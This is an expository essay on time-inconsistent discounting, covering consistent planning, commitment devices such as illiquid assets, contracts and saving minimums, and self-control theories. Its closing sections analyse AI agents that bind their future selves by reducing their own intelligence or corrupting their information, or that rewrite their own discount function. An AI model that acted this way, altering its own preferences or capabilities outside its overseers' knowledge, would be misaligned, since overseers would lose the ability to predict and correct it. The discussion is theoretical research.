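With log utility and a fixed return, the equilibrium takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a self saves a share s of its wealth and consumes the rest. Later selves consume fixed shares of what they inherit, so the choice of s adds ln s to utility in every later period. The weights on those periods add up to βδ + βδ² + βδ³ + …, which is βδ/(1 − δ). The self therefore maximises

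ln(1 − s) + [βδ/(1 − δ)] ln s

The best s satisfies s/(1 − s) = βδ/(1 − δ), which gives

s = βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

The choice of s doesn't depend on the return on saving, because with log utility a higher return adds the same amount to the value of every plan. It doesn't depend on the saving rates of later selves either, so a naive self that wrongly expects its successors to save more chooses the same s as a sophisticated one, for the same reason as in the three-day example.

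With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the saving rate is 0.665/0.715, or about 0.93. For an exponential agent, β = 1 and the formula reduces to s = δ. The present-biased agent therefore saves at the same rate as an exponential agent with a discount factor of about 0.93, and an observer could not distinguish the two from their saving alone. These values of β and δ also describe a composite agent that gives a weight of 0.7 to a subagent with a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.3 to one that cares only about the present. This composite behaves like a single consistent agent when it plans around its later selves, and is only slightly less patient than its more patient subagent.

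This is about as strong as the case against binding and rewriting gets. Its weakness is that every self dislikes the outcome. Suppose that all generations, including the current one, save the same share s. The wealth of the generation j steps ahead then contains a factor of s^j, and the current generation's total utility, leaving out terms that do not involve s, is

14.3 ln(1 − s) + 266 ln s

This is highest at s = 266/280.3, or about 0.949. The table compares several arrangements with the equilibrium and gives the current generation's gain as the percentage increase in wealth that would be equally good for it.

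| Current generation saves | All later generations save | Gain to the current generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.930 | 0.930 | 0 |
| 0.949 | 0.930 | −0.3% |
| 0.949 | 0.949 | 6.1% |
| 0.930 | 0.950 | 6.5% |

The current generation would be willing to save more if all the others did too. Later generations would gain even more from this, since they would also inherit more. But a generation that saves more on its own loses slightly, so none does, and equilibrium saving is too low by every generation's standard. The same applies to the selves of one agent. An observer who sees only a steady saver with a factor of 0.93 would see no sign of the loss.

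The resemblance to an exponential agent is also fragile. Borissov and colleagues studied naive agents whose utility has constant curvature, including logarithmic utility. They proved that, when these agents foresee interest rates correctly, their consumption matches that of some exponential agent if and only if utility is logarithmic or the interest rate is constant. Even with a constant rate, the matching discount factor can depend on the rate. If utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, their formula gives the agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a matching factor of 0.93 when the return is 5 per cent a period and 0.88 when it is 50 per cent. Someone who inferred an exponential discount factor from the agent's behaviour at one return would mispredict its behaviour at the other.

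### When foresight changes the choice

Naive and sophisticated agents behave differently when utility is not logarithmic. The next table repeats the three-day example, still with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, for utility functions that fall more or less steeply than logarithmic utility as consumption shrinks.

| Utility from eating c | Naive agent eats | Sophisticated agent eats |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 0.667, 0.267, 0.067 | 0.690, 0.248, 0.062 |
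| ln c | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 |
| −1/c | 0.414, 0.343, 0.243 | 0.411, 0.345, 0.244 |

With square-root utility, a meagre third day isn't very bad, so the sophisticated agent, foreseeing its successor's greed, responds mainly by eating more itself. With −1/c, a meagre day is very bad, so the agent saves a little extra to protect the third day. The change is small either way, and in smooth saving problems like these, assuming sophistication often matters less than one would expect. Most economists after Laibson assumed it, and Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, complains that they did so without much argument.

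Planning around later selves matters far more when choices are all or nothing. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the first self weights rewards at three successive steps by 2, 1 and 2, while the second self weights the last two by 3 and 1. The first self can stop immediately for a reward of 4, or take a reward of 1 and hand over to the second self. The second self can then take 3 at once, or take 1 and then 3 at the next step.

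| Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|
| Stop: 4 | 8 | – |
| Continue: 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue: 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it hopes for 9, but gets 5. A sophisticated agent sees that the second self will take the early 3, so it stops and gets 8.

Now suppose the early 3 shrinks to 1. The second self no longer wants it and will wait for the later 3, so the sophisticated first self continues and gets 9. It changed its choice because an option it was never going to take became worse. An agent that maximised value with any single discount function would never do this, because if stopping was its best choice before, it would still be the best after an alternative got worse. Lattimore and Hutter use this pair of situations to prove that, in general, no discount function can reproduce what a consistent planner does, so the planner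 that looked exactly like an exponential saver is a special case.

### Endless delay and rival equilibria

Lattimore and Hutter extend the game between selves to any agent that acts in steps, in any environment. Each self chooses one action and applies its own weights to the whole stream of rewards. These weights may change in any way from one self to the next as the agent ages.

Lattimore and Hutter first ask how much an agent loses by having no foresight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's first self loses at most roughly the sum of the changes in its discount weights from one step to the next. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function are therefore harmless. But modest changes at every step can add up to a large one, and Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment where the loss comes close to the limit.

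The agent that always looks two steps ahead can stop for a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it is naive, it never collects a reward. A sophisticated agent can't postpone forever, because if it expected all its later selves to continue, the only reward within its two-step horizon would come from stopping now, and it would stop. Each self stops if it expects the next self to continue. If it expects the next self to stop, it continues, because the next reward is larger and still within its horizon.

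Two patterns satisfy this. Either the selves at odd-numbered steps stop and those at even-numbered steps continue, or the reverse. In the first pattern, the agent stops immediately for 1/2. In the second, it continues once and stops for 2/3. Foresight keeps the agent from earning nothing, but it doesn't determine which of the two rewards the agent gets. The first self prefers the second pattern and can act on that preference by continuing. This works only if the second self also expects the second pattern. If it expects the first, it will continue too and leave the third self to stop.

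Both patterns are subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning no self, after any history, could do better by changing only its own action. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an equilibrium exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and if rewards in the far future contribute vanishingly little to its total. Their proof first cuts the environment off after a fixed number of steps. The last self then has a simple choice, and working backwards from it gives an equilibrium. As the cut-off moves further into the future, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a single policy, which is an equilibrium for the original endless problem.

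The restriction to finitely many actions matters because, as Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) show in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Strotz's consistent planning may not be well defined with infinitely many choices. The planner also has to know exactly how it will discount at every later step, which is hard for a person but perhaps not for a program with a written discount function.

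Multiple equilibria are a common problem, even in ordinary saving. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2000) found a continuum of equilibria for an agent with quasi-hyperbolic preferences and no end date, whose selves base their decisions only on current wealth. An agent that expects to save a lot tomorrow gains more from saving today, because the next self will pass much of the money on to a period that today's self values more than the next self does. An agent with the same preferences and wealth that expects to squander its savings has less reason to save. Each then acts in a way that proves its expectation correct. In their version with log utility and diminishing returns, the equilibrium with a closed-form solution leaves today's self worse off, at some levels of wealth, than another equilibrium with more saving.

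Krusell and Smith's extra equilibria rely on saving rules that jump at particular levels of wealth. They prove that these equilibria exist only within a limited range of wealth, so it isn't obvious that a real agent would find one. Still, the extra equilibria show that planning around later selves doesn't always determine a single plan. Lattimore and Hutter take this ambiguity as another reason to give artificial agents time-consistent discounting from the start.

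### Personal rules and precedents

If expectations can select among equilibria, an agent might be able to reach a good one by changing what it expects. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people do something like this with *personal rules*. A person who treats today's choice as a precedent for similar choices later compares two series of rewards rather than one small reward with one large one. Present bias has less influence over this comparison because most of each series lies in the future.

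When the hyperbolic agent chooses on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday, it gives in and takes the 16, because it values the 30 at only 15. This changes if the agent expects the same choice a week later and believes it will then do whatever it does now. Giving in twice is worth 16 + 16/8 = 18, while waiting twice is worth 15 + 30/9 ≈ 18.3, so a single repetition is enough to make the agent wait.

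All of this depends on the belief that next week's self will copy today's. It might do so if the selves follow what game theorists call a *trigger strategy*, in which players cooperate until somebody defects and then stop. Krusell and Smith cite work by Laibson (1994) and by Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (1999) that finds many equilibria of this kind in similar saving problems. In the example with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, suppose each self saves 0.949 if every earlier self has done so, and otherwise saves 0.930. With log utility, a self that breaks the rule does best to save 0.930, whatever the others do. Its successors then save 0.930 as well, which gives it the ordinary equilibrium. Keeping the rule is as good for it as having 6.1 per cent more wealth, so every self has an interest in keeping the rule even though no self has bound another. The power to dictate all later saving would be worth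 only slightly more to the current self, at 6.5 per cent.

Benhabib and Bisin (2005), in *Modeling internal commitment mechanisms and self-control*, criticise economists for leaving self-control out of their models. The usual models let each self respond only to present circumstances such as wealth, not to how earlier selves behaved. This assumes that the agent has no self-control, so it is unsurprising that the models imply a need for outside help. They add that the experiments that revealed present bias were designed to avoid situations in which subjects would try to control themselves.

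The trigger strategy relies on a threat that later selves may not carry out. If one self lapses, the next self and all those after it are supposed to save 0.930. But the next self would also prefer a future in which everyone saves 0.949, and nothing prevents it from declaring the lapse an exception and starting again. If the current self expects this forgiveness, it can lapse without being punished and gain another 0.3 per cent. The next self can use the same "just this once" reasoning. Asheim (1997) argued that consistent planning needs a stricter standard than subgame perfection, and he linked that standard to renegotiation-proofness, the requirement that the parties to an agreement would not want to replace it later. The trigger strategy seems to fail that test, because after a lapse all the remaining selves would rather drop the punishment.

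It also fails when the last day is known. In the three-day example, the third self eats what is left and cannot reward or punish the second self, so no rule can stop the second self from taking its two thirds.

A lapse might instead do damage that later selves can't undo by forgiving it. Benhabib and Bisin mention a 2004 theory by Bénabou and Tirole in which selves have different information and learn from what earlier selves did. A person who is unsure of their own willpower may treat one broken resolution as evidence that the rest will fail too, and give up. Fear of producing that evidence gives each self a reason to comply. This explains well why people care about small lapses, but it wouldn't help an agent that can read its own discount function, because the agent would learn nothing new from a lapse.

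### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), rejects the idea that each self should choose afresh. Selden and Wei borrow his term "resolute" and define a resolute agent as one that keeps to its original plan even if its tastes have changed. In the three-day example, a resolute agent eats 0.25 on the second day because that was the plan, although by then it would prefer 0.33. McClennen defends this as a form of cooperation between selves that can leave all of them better off than consistent planning would.

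Whether all the selves would be better off if they were all resolute depends on the problem. In the saving example, each self makes a small sacrifice and benefits from the sacrifices of every later self, so they all prefer universal resoluteness to the equilibrium. In the three-day example, the second self values the plan at ln 0.25 + 0.5 ln 0.25 = −2.08 and its own preferred division at −1.99, so it loses by being resolute. The first self gains but has already eaten its share, and the third self has nothing to offer the second in return.

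Even where every self would benefit from resoluteness, the current self gains from the resoluteness of later selves, not from its own. Unless its choice affects theirs, it does best to save 0.930 and hope that they save 0.949. It may agree that an agent made of resolute selves would do better and still have no reason, by its own preferences, to be resolute itself. Lattimore and Hutter concede that it isn't always clear, philosophically, that players should choose a subgame-perfect equilibrium. That leaves McClennen's proposal open as an account of what a rational agent ought to do, but a sophisticated agent has to predict what its later selves will do, and it is naive if it predicts resoluteness without grounds.

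Strotz thought that most people are born with a present-biased discount function and that parents and social pressure teach them to act on an exponential one. He suggested that this training changes some people's tastes, so they stop feeling the conflict. Others learn only to behave consistently, and their original preferences still occasionally break through in what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

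Benhabib and Bisin describe a mechanism that could produce the second pattern. In their model, an automatic process pushes the agent towards immediate consumption, while a controlled process maintains the original plan, which takes attention. The agent sticks to the plan when the regret it would expect from abandoning it outweighs the effort of that attention. It therefore gives in to small temptations and resists those that would seriously disrupt its plans. They argue that this fits evidence that people's spending reacts less strongly to large windfalls than to small ones, but acknowledge that nobody had tested the neural side of the theory with brain imaging.

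Training and attention can make a self comply, but neither gives it a reason it would accept based on its present-biased preferences alone. A resolute agent also relies on something besides those preferences when it chooses, such as an upbringing, a habit or a decision procedure that gives weight to past plans. An agent that already has this can leave its later selves unbound, but one that lacks it would have to acquire it, which would mean changing how it makes decisions.

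## Binding later selves in advance

An agent that can't rely on its later selves may still be able to limit what they can do. Strotz thought that, under certainty, a person who foresees the conflict will always prefer binding later selves to consistent planning. An agent that can bind its later selves can choose any plan its resources allow, including every plan open to the consistent planner. If binding is free and today's self knows what it will want done, binding can't leave today's self worse off, and it leaves that self better off whenever later selves would have departed from its favourite plan.

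Strotz gave everyday examples of precommitment. He took his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have earned. People bought insurance policies and joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor returns, and actors hired firms to manage their money. He suggested that the "supreme device" was joining the army, or perhaps marriage. He expected people to regret these commitments later, at least for a while, since nobody needs to be bound to something they will still want to do.

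Strotz's list also included debt. A worker who takes on a new debt as soon as the last one is paid off binds later selves to pay for something enjoyed now. Binding can therefore indulge impatience as well as restrain it, and Strotz thought its merit depended on when it took effect. He would trust someone in the mid-1950s to divide money between 1960 and 1970, because both dates were far enough away for the person to treat them evenly. He worried about commitments that gave immediate pleasure but left the person worse off later.

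The three-day food example also shows that binding enforces the preferences of whichever self does the binding, including that self's bias towards its own present. If the first self can bind the second to its plan, it still eats half the food itself. If the agent had bound itself a day earlier, when all three days lay in the future, it would have chosen a third for each day.

### What binding is worth

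With β = 0.5, the first self in the food example values the two outcomes as follows:

- Bound (0.50, 0.25, 0.25): ln 0.50 + 0.5 ln 0.25 + 0.5 ln 0.25 = −2.079
- Unbound (0.50, 0.33, 0.17): ln 0.50 + 0.5 ln 0.333 + 0.5 ln 0.167 = −2.138

The difference is 0.059, as before. To turn this into a price, suppose the agent gives up a share p of its food in return for binding. It then eats 1 − p times as much on each day, which changes the first self's utility by (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ln(1 − p), or 2 ln(1 − p). The highest price it would pay satisfies

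2 ln(1 − p) = −0.0589

so p = 1 − e^(−0.0294), or about 2.9 per cent.

The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Most the first self would pay to bind |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.1 | 8.8% |

A mildly biased agent gains almost nothing by binding, because its second self would depart only slightly from the plan. The most an agent would give up to bind itself peaks at just under 9 per cent, when β is about 0.12. It falls towards zero as β falls further, because an agent that hardly cares about later days won't give up much to have its food divided well between them. So even where Strotz's argument holds, a small fee or inconvenience can make binding not worthwhile.

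### Laibson's illiquid asset

Laibson modelled a form of binding that needs no contract. The consumer in his model can hold two assets with the same return. One is liquid and can be spent at any time. The other is illiquid, meaning that the consumer has to start selling it or borrowing against it one period before the money arrives.

In each period, the self in charge receives its wages and whatever liquid savings the previous self left. It decides how much of this cash to consume. It then divides the remaining wealth between the two assets, which determines how much cash the next self will have besides wages. The next self can order a sale of the illiquid asset, but only a later self can spend the proceeds.

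This is enough to solve the three-day problem. The first self eats 0.50 and puts 0.25 in the liquid asset and 0.25 in the illiquid one. The second self would like to eat 0.33 but has only 0.25 available. Selling the illiquid asset wouldn't help, because the proceeds would arrive on the third day, as the first self intended.

The delay also means that a self deciding whether to sell compares the next period with later ones, since it can't consume the proceeds immediately. All of these periods lie in its future and carry the same factor β, which cancels out. A present-biased self therefore makes these sales as patiently as an exponential agent with discount factor δ would. In Laibson's model of a whole economy, the amount of capital people hold in the long run doesn't depend on β.

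An illiquid asset can't limit spending from wages, because earlier selves can't withhold them. Suppose the agent starts with 0.50 and earns the other 0.50 on the second day. The first self eats what it has, and the second self, free to spend all of its wages, eats 0.33, as it would without an illiquid asset. In one of Laibson's examples, wages alternate between high and low, and earlier selves leave extra cash for the low periods. They can't stop later selves from spending high wages, so when income changes by a predictable 1 per cent, consumption changes by about 0.4 per cent, even though the consumer's wealth is about three times annual income. Laibson offered this as an explanation for the finding that people's spending follows their expected income more closely than standard theory predicts.

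Laibson also reported that at the end of 1994, more than two thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was in illiquid forms such as pensions, houses and land. A means of binding was therefore widely available, but people also buy houses to live in and choose pensions for the tax relief. His model also predicts that people will have no money left in their bank accounts after deciding what to consume. This is plainly wrong, as he acknowledged, and he suggested that people keep some cash for unexpected needs, which the model leaves out.

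### Why easier credit can do harm

If a self can borrow against the illiquid asset and get the money at once, the asset no longer binds that self, who can spend the value of the illiquid savings as well as wages and liquid savings. Laibson was thinking of credit cards. The share of American families with a card from a third-party issuer rose from 16 per cent in 1970 to 54 per cent in 1989.

With instant credit, today's self likes being able to spend more now but dislikes that every later self can do the same. Laibson calculated the one-off payment that would persuade a consumer to move from an economy with delayed credit to one with instant credit. The payment is 1.6 per cent of a year's output at β = 0.8, 9.0 per cent at β = 0.6, and 29.5 per cent at β = 0.4. When β is very close to zero, the consumer prefers instant credit, because the chance to spend nearly everything now outweighs any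 concern about later selves.

With β = 0.6, the move to instant credit in Laibson's model eventually reduces the capital stock from 3.0 times annual output to 2.7 times. Laibson pointed out that the American personal saving rate averaged 7.3 per cent from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 per cent over the next ten years, when instant credit had become common. The timing fits his explanation, but much else changed in the 1980s. Consumers in the model never face an emergency, so the calculation leaves out the most obvious benefit of instant credit, which is access to money when an emergency happens.

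### Later selves who undo the contract

An agent might instead sign a contract that forces its next self to save. Laibson argued that this might not work because the next self will want to renegotiate, and the outsider who holds the contract has little reason to refuse. If there is a known last period, the self in the second-to-last period would renegotiate, which gives the self before it reason to do the same, and so on back to the start.

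In the three-day example, once the second self is bound to eat 0.25, it would give up as much as 5.5 per cent of the remaining food to be free to divide it as it likes. That is about 0.028 of the original unit, almost as much as the 0.029 that the first self would give up for the binding. If the holder of the contract would accept such an offer, a sophisticated first self will foresee this and give up nothing for the binding.

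Laibson's other reason is that American courts make people who break a contract compensate the other party for the loss, but generally won't enforce a penalty meant only to deter them from breaking it. An outsider who has promised to hold someone's savings loses nothing if that person fails to save, so there is nothing to compensate. For the same reason, a court would probably not enforce the $1,000 promise to a roommate in Miller and Yampolskiy's example, since an untidy room doesn't cost the roommate anything like $1,000. An illiquid asset doesn't depend on a court, because the delay in getting money out of it is what binds the person.

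### Uncertainty about later needs

Strotz thought the puzzle was why people didn't bind themselves more often. He answered that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, and will even pay to keep their options open.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best compromise. In their model, an agent has a fixed sum to divide between spending c in one period and saving k for the next. How much it needs the money in the first period depends on a number θ, which averages 1. Before that period, a planning self decides which combinations of c and k to allow. The spending self then learns θ and picks one of them. If utility from spending is U and utility from savings is W, the two selves value a combination at

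- planning self: θU(c) + W(k)
- spending self: θU(c) + βW(k)

If an outsider could check θ, the planning self could sign a contract specifying the right c for each level of need. But only the spending self observes θ, and it has a motive to exaggerate. Dividing its utility by β shows that it ranks the options as the planning self would if the need were θ/β. With β = 0.5, the spending self treats every need as twice its actual size.

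Let θ_max be the greatest possible need. A spending self whose need is above βθ_max wants to spend more than the planning self would want at any level of need, so there is no point in giving it any discretion. Amador and colleagues proved that the best set of options always gives the neediest selves the same combination of spending and saving, as a minimum level of saving does. A minimum with complete freedom to save more is the best possible rule as long as high needs don't become rarer too abruptly. Let F(θ) be the probability of a need no greater than θ, and f its density. The exact condition is that (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ) never falls as θ rises to the point where the minimum starts to bind.

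When the condition fails, the planning self can do better with a more complicated rule. The rule might forbid some intermediate levels of saving, or even discourage the spending self from choosing some options by requiring it to throw away money if it does. The analysis leaves out insurance, which would move money from times of low need to times of high need.

Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and both utilities are logarithmic. The minimum then starts to bind at θ = 1.5β/(2 − β). The table compares three arrangements with what the planning self would choose if it could observe θ. Each loss is the share of the money the planning self would give up to have that ideal instead.

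| β | Loss with no binding | Loss with a fixed plan | Loss with the best minimum | Minimum saving | How often it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 42% | 27% |
| 0.7 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 46% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 50% | 100% |

At β = 0.9, a fixed plan to spend half the money does about eight times as much harm as the bias it is meant to correct. At β = 0.5, the bias is so strong that the planning self gives up all flexibility. Between these values, a minimum is clearly better than both total freedom and a fixed plan. Strotz's answer therefore explains why a mildly biased agent wouldn't bind itself, but it is less convincing for a strongly biased agent unless that agent's needs vary a lot.

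The agent can impose the minimum by putting that amount in an asset it can't spend until the second period. Laibson's illiquid asset is therefore the best possible device here, and Amador and colleagues report that this remains true over many periods if each period's need is independent of the last.

Governments face a similar problem. Halac and Yared model a present-biased government that privately observes economic shocks, which can persist from one period to the next. A fiscal constitution can limit the government's spending, but it can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock. Like any contract that doesn't cover every situation, it will be too strict in some cases and too loose in others, so it may be best to leave the government some discretion.

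### Binding to avoid temptation

So far, the agent has bound itself because it expected to disagree with a later self. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the same behaviour without any change in preferences. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. She might manage to resist the hamburger at another restaurant, but resisting takes effort, so she goes to a vegetarian one.

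In this theory, the value of a set of options A depends on what the agent chooses and on what tempts it:

U(A) = max over A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over A of v(y)

Here u is the value of an option when there is no alternative, and v measures how tempting it is. The agent chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the chosen one.

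Suppose the agent chooses on Tuesday between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday, and discounts exponentially with a daily factor of 0.9. Then u is 16 for the first option and 27 for the second. Only immediate consumption is tempting, so v is zero for the 30. If v is 8 for the 16, the agent compares 16 + 8 = 24 with 27 and waits. But the self-control needed to resist the 16 lowers its utility by 8, so the choice is worth only 19. If v is 12, the agent compares 28 with 27 and gives in, and the choice is worth 16. In both cases, having only the 30 available would be worth 27.

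A present-biased agent would pay nothing to remove an option that it expected to refuse. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent might pay a lot, as it would when v is 8. When their agent expects to give in, it can behave just like a present-biased one. On Monday it can effortlessly choose the 30 for Wednesday over the 16 for Tuesday, because neither would change what it consumes that day. On Tuesday it takes the 16. In *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) use this mechanism to explain the preference reversals seen in experiments, while keeping preferences the same from one period to the next.

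The two theories differ on whether binding is good for the agent. If a present-biased agent removes the 16 on Monday, its Monday self gains and its Tuesday self loses, and there is no neutral self to judge between them. In the temptation theory, the agent is better off on both days without the 16, and agrees on Tuesday that it is. Gul and Pesendorfer later made the same point about an agent that chooses an illiquid asset over a liquid one. Both theories fit what the agent does, so its choices alone can't show whether the illiquid asset settled a conflict between its selves or spared it from struggling with temptation.

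The older explanation fits better for a program that only adds up discounted rewards, because removing an option it was going to refuse doesn't change its total. It would have a reason to avoid temptation only if its objective also depended on the options it turned down.

### What binding could mean for an AI

The economic theory applies to an AI system whose earlier and later selves disagree about how to use a resource such as money or computing time. The earlier self could spend the resource on something that only brings benefits later, or lock it up so that withdrawals take time. A system that put a quarter of its computing budget behind a one-day delay would be using Laibson's asset. As with that asset, the delay would not restrict any new budget that arrived in the meantime.

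The agent could also hand the decision to another system with instructions to follow today's plan. This works only if the other system will refuse to renegotiate. If that system can't observe the agent's later needs, the agent must also decide how much discretion to leave to a later self that will exaggerate them, which is the problem Amador and colleagues study.

Miller and Yampolskiy consider a more drastic method, in which an artificial general intelligence might deliberately reduce the intelligence and resources of its future self, or withhold or corrupt some of its information. The future self would know what its past self had wanted, that the two mostly agreed, and that its past self could make much better decisions. It might then follow the old plan for fear of making a serious mistake by itself.

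When the selves nearly agree, a small handicap could be enough to make the later self follow the earlier one's instruction. On Tuesday, the hyperbolic agent values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15. If it had a one in ten chance of making a mistake in its own choice and getting nothing, taking the 16 would be worth only 14.4. It would then do better to follow Monday's instruction to choose the 30, provided it could do so reliably.

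Miller and Yampolskiy see two problems with making the future self less intelligent. The weakened self may make poor decisions, and the method fails if that self could face too many different situations for the past self to say in advance what to do in each. These problems compound each other, because in an unforeseen situation the agent would need the intelligence it has given up.

The three-day example gives a sense of how little incompetence it takes to cancel the gain from binding. Suppose the first self can make the second follow the plan only by handicapping it, so that it wastes a share q of the food it inherits. The first self gives the two later days a combined weight of 1, so the waste lowers its utility by −ln(1 − q), while binding raises it by 0.059. The first self therefore gains only if q is below about 5.7 per cent. A system doing complicated work could easily lose more than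 that by making itself less intelligent. Changing what the later self wants, if the agent can do it, would leave that self's intelligence intact.

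## Rewriting the discount function

An agent that can edit its own preferences doesn't have to bind a later self that disagrees with it, because it can remove the disagreement. Contributors to LessWrong have often assumed that a capable agent would do this. They usually argue that an otherwise rational agent that discounts hyperbolically will notice that its later self is going to undo its plans, and will change its own code to prevent that. There is a good argument that it would. But after the change, the agent usually wouldn't discount exponentially, even though exponential functions are the only functions of delay that keep plans consistent.

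### Preserving a formula and preserving a preference

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives a well-known reason to expect the opposite in *AGI-08 Talk*. He argues that AI systems will want to preserve their utility functions, because an agent that changes its goals will do less in future for the things it cares about now. Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion formally for agents that foresee the effects of a change and judge them by their current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent that judges changes by its present values will modify neither its utility function nor its temporal discount.

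This is right for an agent that is merely impatient. Suppose an exponential agent with a daily discount factor of 0.5 could give tomorrow's self a factor of 0.9. Tomorrow's self would then wait for rewards that today's self thinks aren't worth the wait, so today's self refuses. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies exponential agents whose discount factor differs from the correct one. It finds that the ability to self-modify doesn't increase the worst-case loss from this error, and that the loss doesn't grow over time. Such an agent wants neither to correct its discount factor nor to make it worse.

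A present-biased agent, however, can't preserve its preferences by leaving its code alone. On Monday, the hyperbolic agent gives Wednesday two thirds of the weight it gives Tuesday, but on Tuesday the same formula gives Wednesday only half. Monday's self can preserve the formula or its preference between the two days, but not both. If it cares about the rewards and not about the code, it will change the formula, for the same reason that agents are usually expected to leave their goals alone.

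Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion through an exception that Omohundro allows and credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for retribution and let its opponents see it, which would make its threats credible. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI that makes itself dislike giving in to blackmail. They infer that an agent may change its preferences whenever doing so improves how other agents behave, and they argue that a time-inconsistent agent's later selves are, in a sense, other agents. Rewriting is easier to justify here than in the blackmail case, because a later self acts on whatever preferences it has and, unlike a blackmailer, does not have to be convinced that they have changed.

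Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to remove their own irrationalities before others can exploit them. Miller and Yampolskiy don't rely on this, because they don't think present bias is irrational in the economist's sense. Each self can have complete and transitive preferences and act on them perfectly, yet disagree with another self as two people can. That disagreement can give an agent a motive to rewrite its discount function even if nobody could exploit the agent.

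### Fixing today's weights to dates

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent starts with a weight of 1/(1 + t) on a reward t periods ahead. If m is the number of periods since the rewrite, the new weight is

1/(1 + t + m)

Nothing changes on the day of the rewrite, when m is zero. Each day after that, m rises by one and the delay to any given date falls by one, so the weight on that date stays the same. The rewrite therefore replaces discounting by delay with discounting by calendar date.

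If the agent makes this change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The immediate 16 has a weight of 1/(1 + 0 + 1) = 1/2, and the 30, a day away, has a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3. These are the weights Monday's self gave them, so the agent waits. Monday's self would give up any amount less than 2 to make this change, just as it would to have the 16 removed.

If the agent delays the rewrite until Tuesday, it doesn't help Monday's self. Tuesday's self would fix its own weights, 1 on Tuesday and 1/2 on Wednesday, and take the 16. Every self would like to fix its own weights, and the first one to do so decides for the later ones if the change lasts.

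The theorem by Lattimore and Hutter shows why Monday's self can't do better. Later selves will carry out Monday's plans in every situation only if their weights are proportional to Monday's. An exponential function meets this condition only if Monday's weights already fall by a constant factor from Tuesday onwards, and hyperbolic weights don't. A daily factor of 2/3 would be correct for the choice between Tuesday and Wednesday, but for a one-day wait starting ten days after the rewrite, Monday's self would want a factor of 11/12. An exponential agent with a factor of 2/3 would then refuse to wait a day for a reward 40 per cent larger, although Monday's self would want it to wait.

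The rewritten agent becomes more and more patient. The original agent always gives tomorrow half the weight of today. The rewritten one does so only on the day of the change. It gives tomorrow 67 per cent of today's weight one day later, 91 per cent after nine days and 99 per cent after 99 days. Monday's self isn't being generous to its successors here, since it simply never cared much whether a reward came on day 99 or day 100. But someone watching the agent would see it go from demanding double for a day's wait to accepting 1 per cent extra, all as the result of a single change. (In a composite agent, fixing the weights to dates also affects which subagents get their way.)

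The agent needs a clock to keep track of m. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that relativity complicates this, because time passes more slowly for an agent that travels near the speed of light or stays near a black hole. If an agent sends a copy of itself to another solar system, the copy may return with a smaller m and disagree with the original about what is worth waiting for. Agents that stay on one planet could ignore this problem.

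### Patience that starts tomorrow

The best rewrite is simpler for an agent that discounts quasi-hyperbolically. Today's self gives later periods the weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Only the ratios between these weights matter to later selves, so they will carry out today's plan if they discount exponentially with factor δ. The agent needs to set β to 1, starting tomorrow. Setting it to 1 today would also change today's choice, which today's self doesn't want.

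The three-day food example, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, shows how much the starting date matters. The last column values each outcome using the first self's original weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Rewrite | Eaten on each day | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, starting tomorrow | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | −2.079 |
| Exponential with factor 0.68, starting today | 0.466, 0.318, 0.216 | −2.102 |
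| None | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | −2.138 |
| Exponential with factor 0.5, starting today | 0.571, 0.286, 0.143 | −2.159 |
| Equal weights, starting today | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −2.197 |

In the top and bottom rows, the agent adopts the same preference on different days. If it starts tomorrow, the first self eats its half and the other two share the rest equally. If it starts today, the first self gives up a sixth of a unit that it would rather eat. The agent loses 0.059 by starting today, exactly as much as it gains by starting tomorrow. A present-biased agent would therefore give up as much to become patient tomorrow as to avoid becoming patient today.

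The exponential with factor 0.5 has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. It makes the agent time-consistent but leaves the first self worse off than no change would. The second self still eats two thirds of what it inherits, because it gives the third day half the weight of its own. The first self also eats more than it originally wanted to, because the rewrite has halved its weight on the third day. The first self benefits from consistency only if the agent follows the right plan. The best constant factor, about 0.68, captures roughly three fifths of the possible gain, so it would be worth using if the agent couldn't install anything more complicated.

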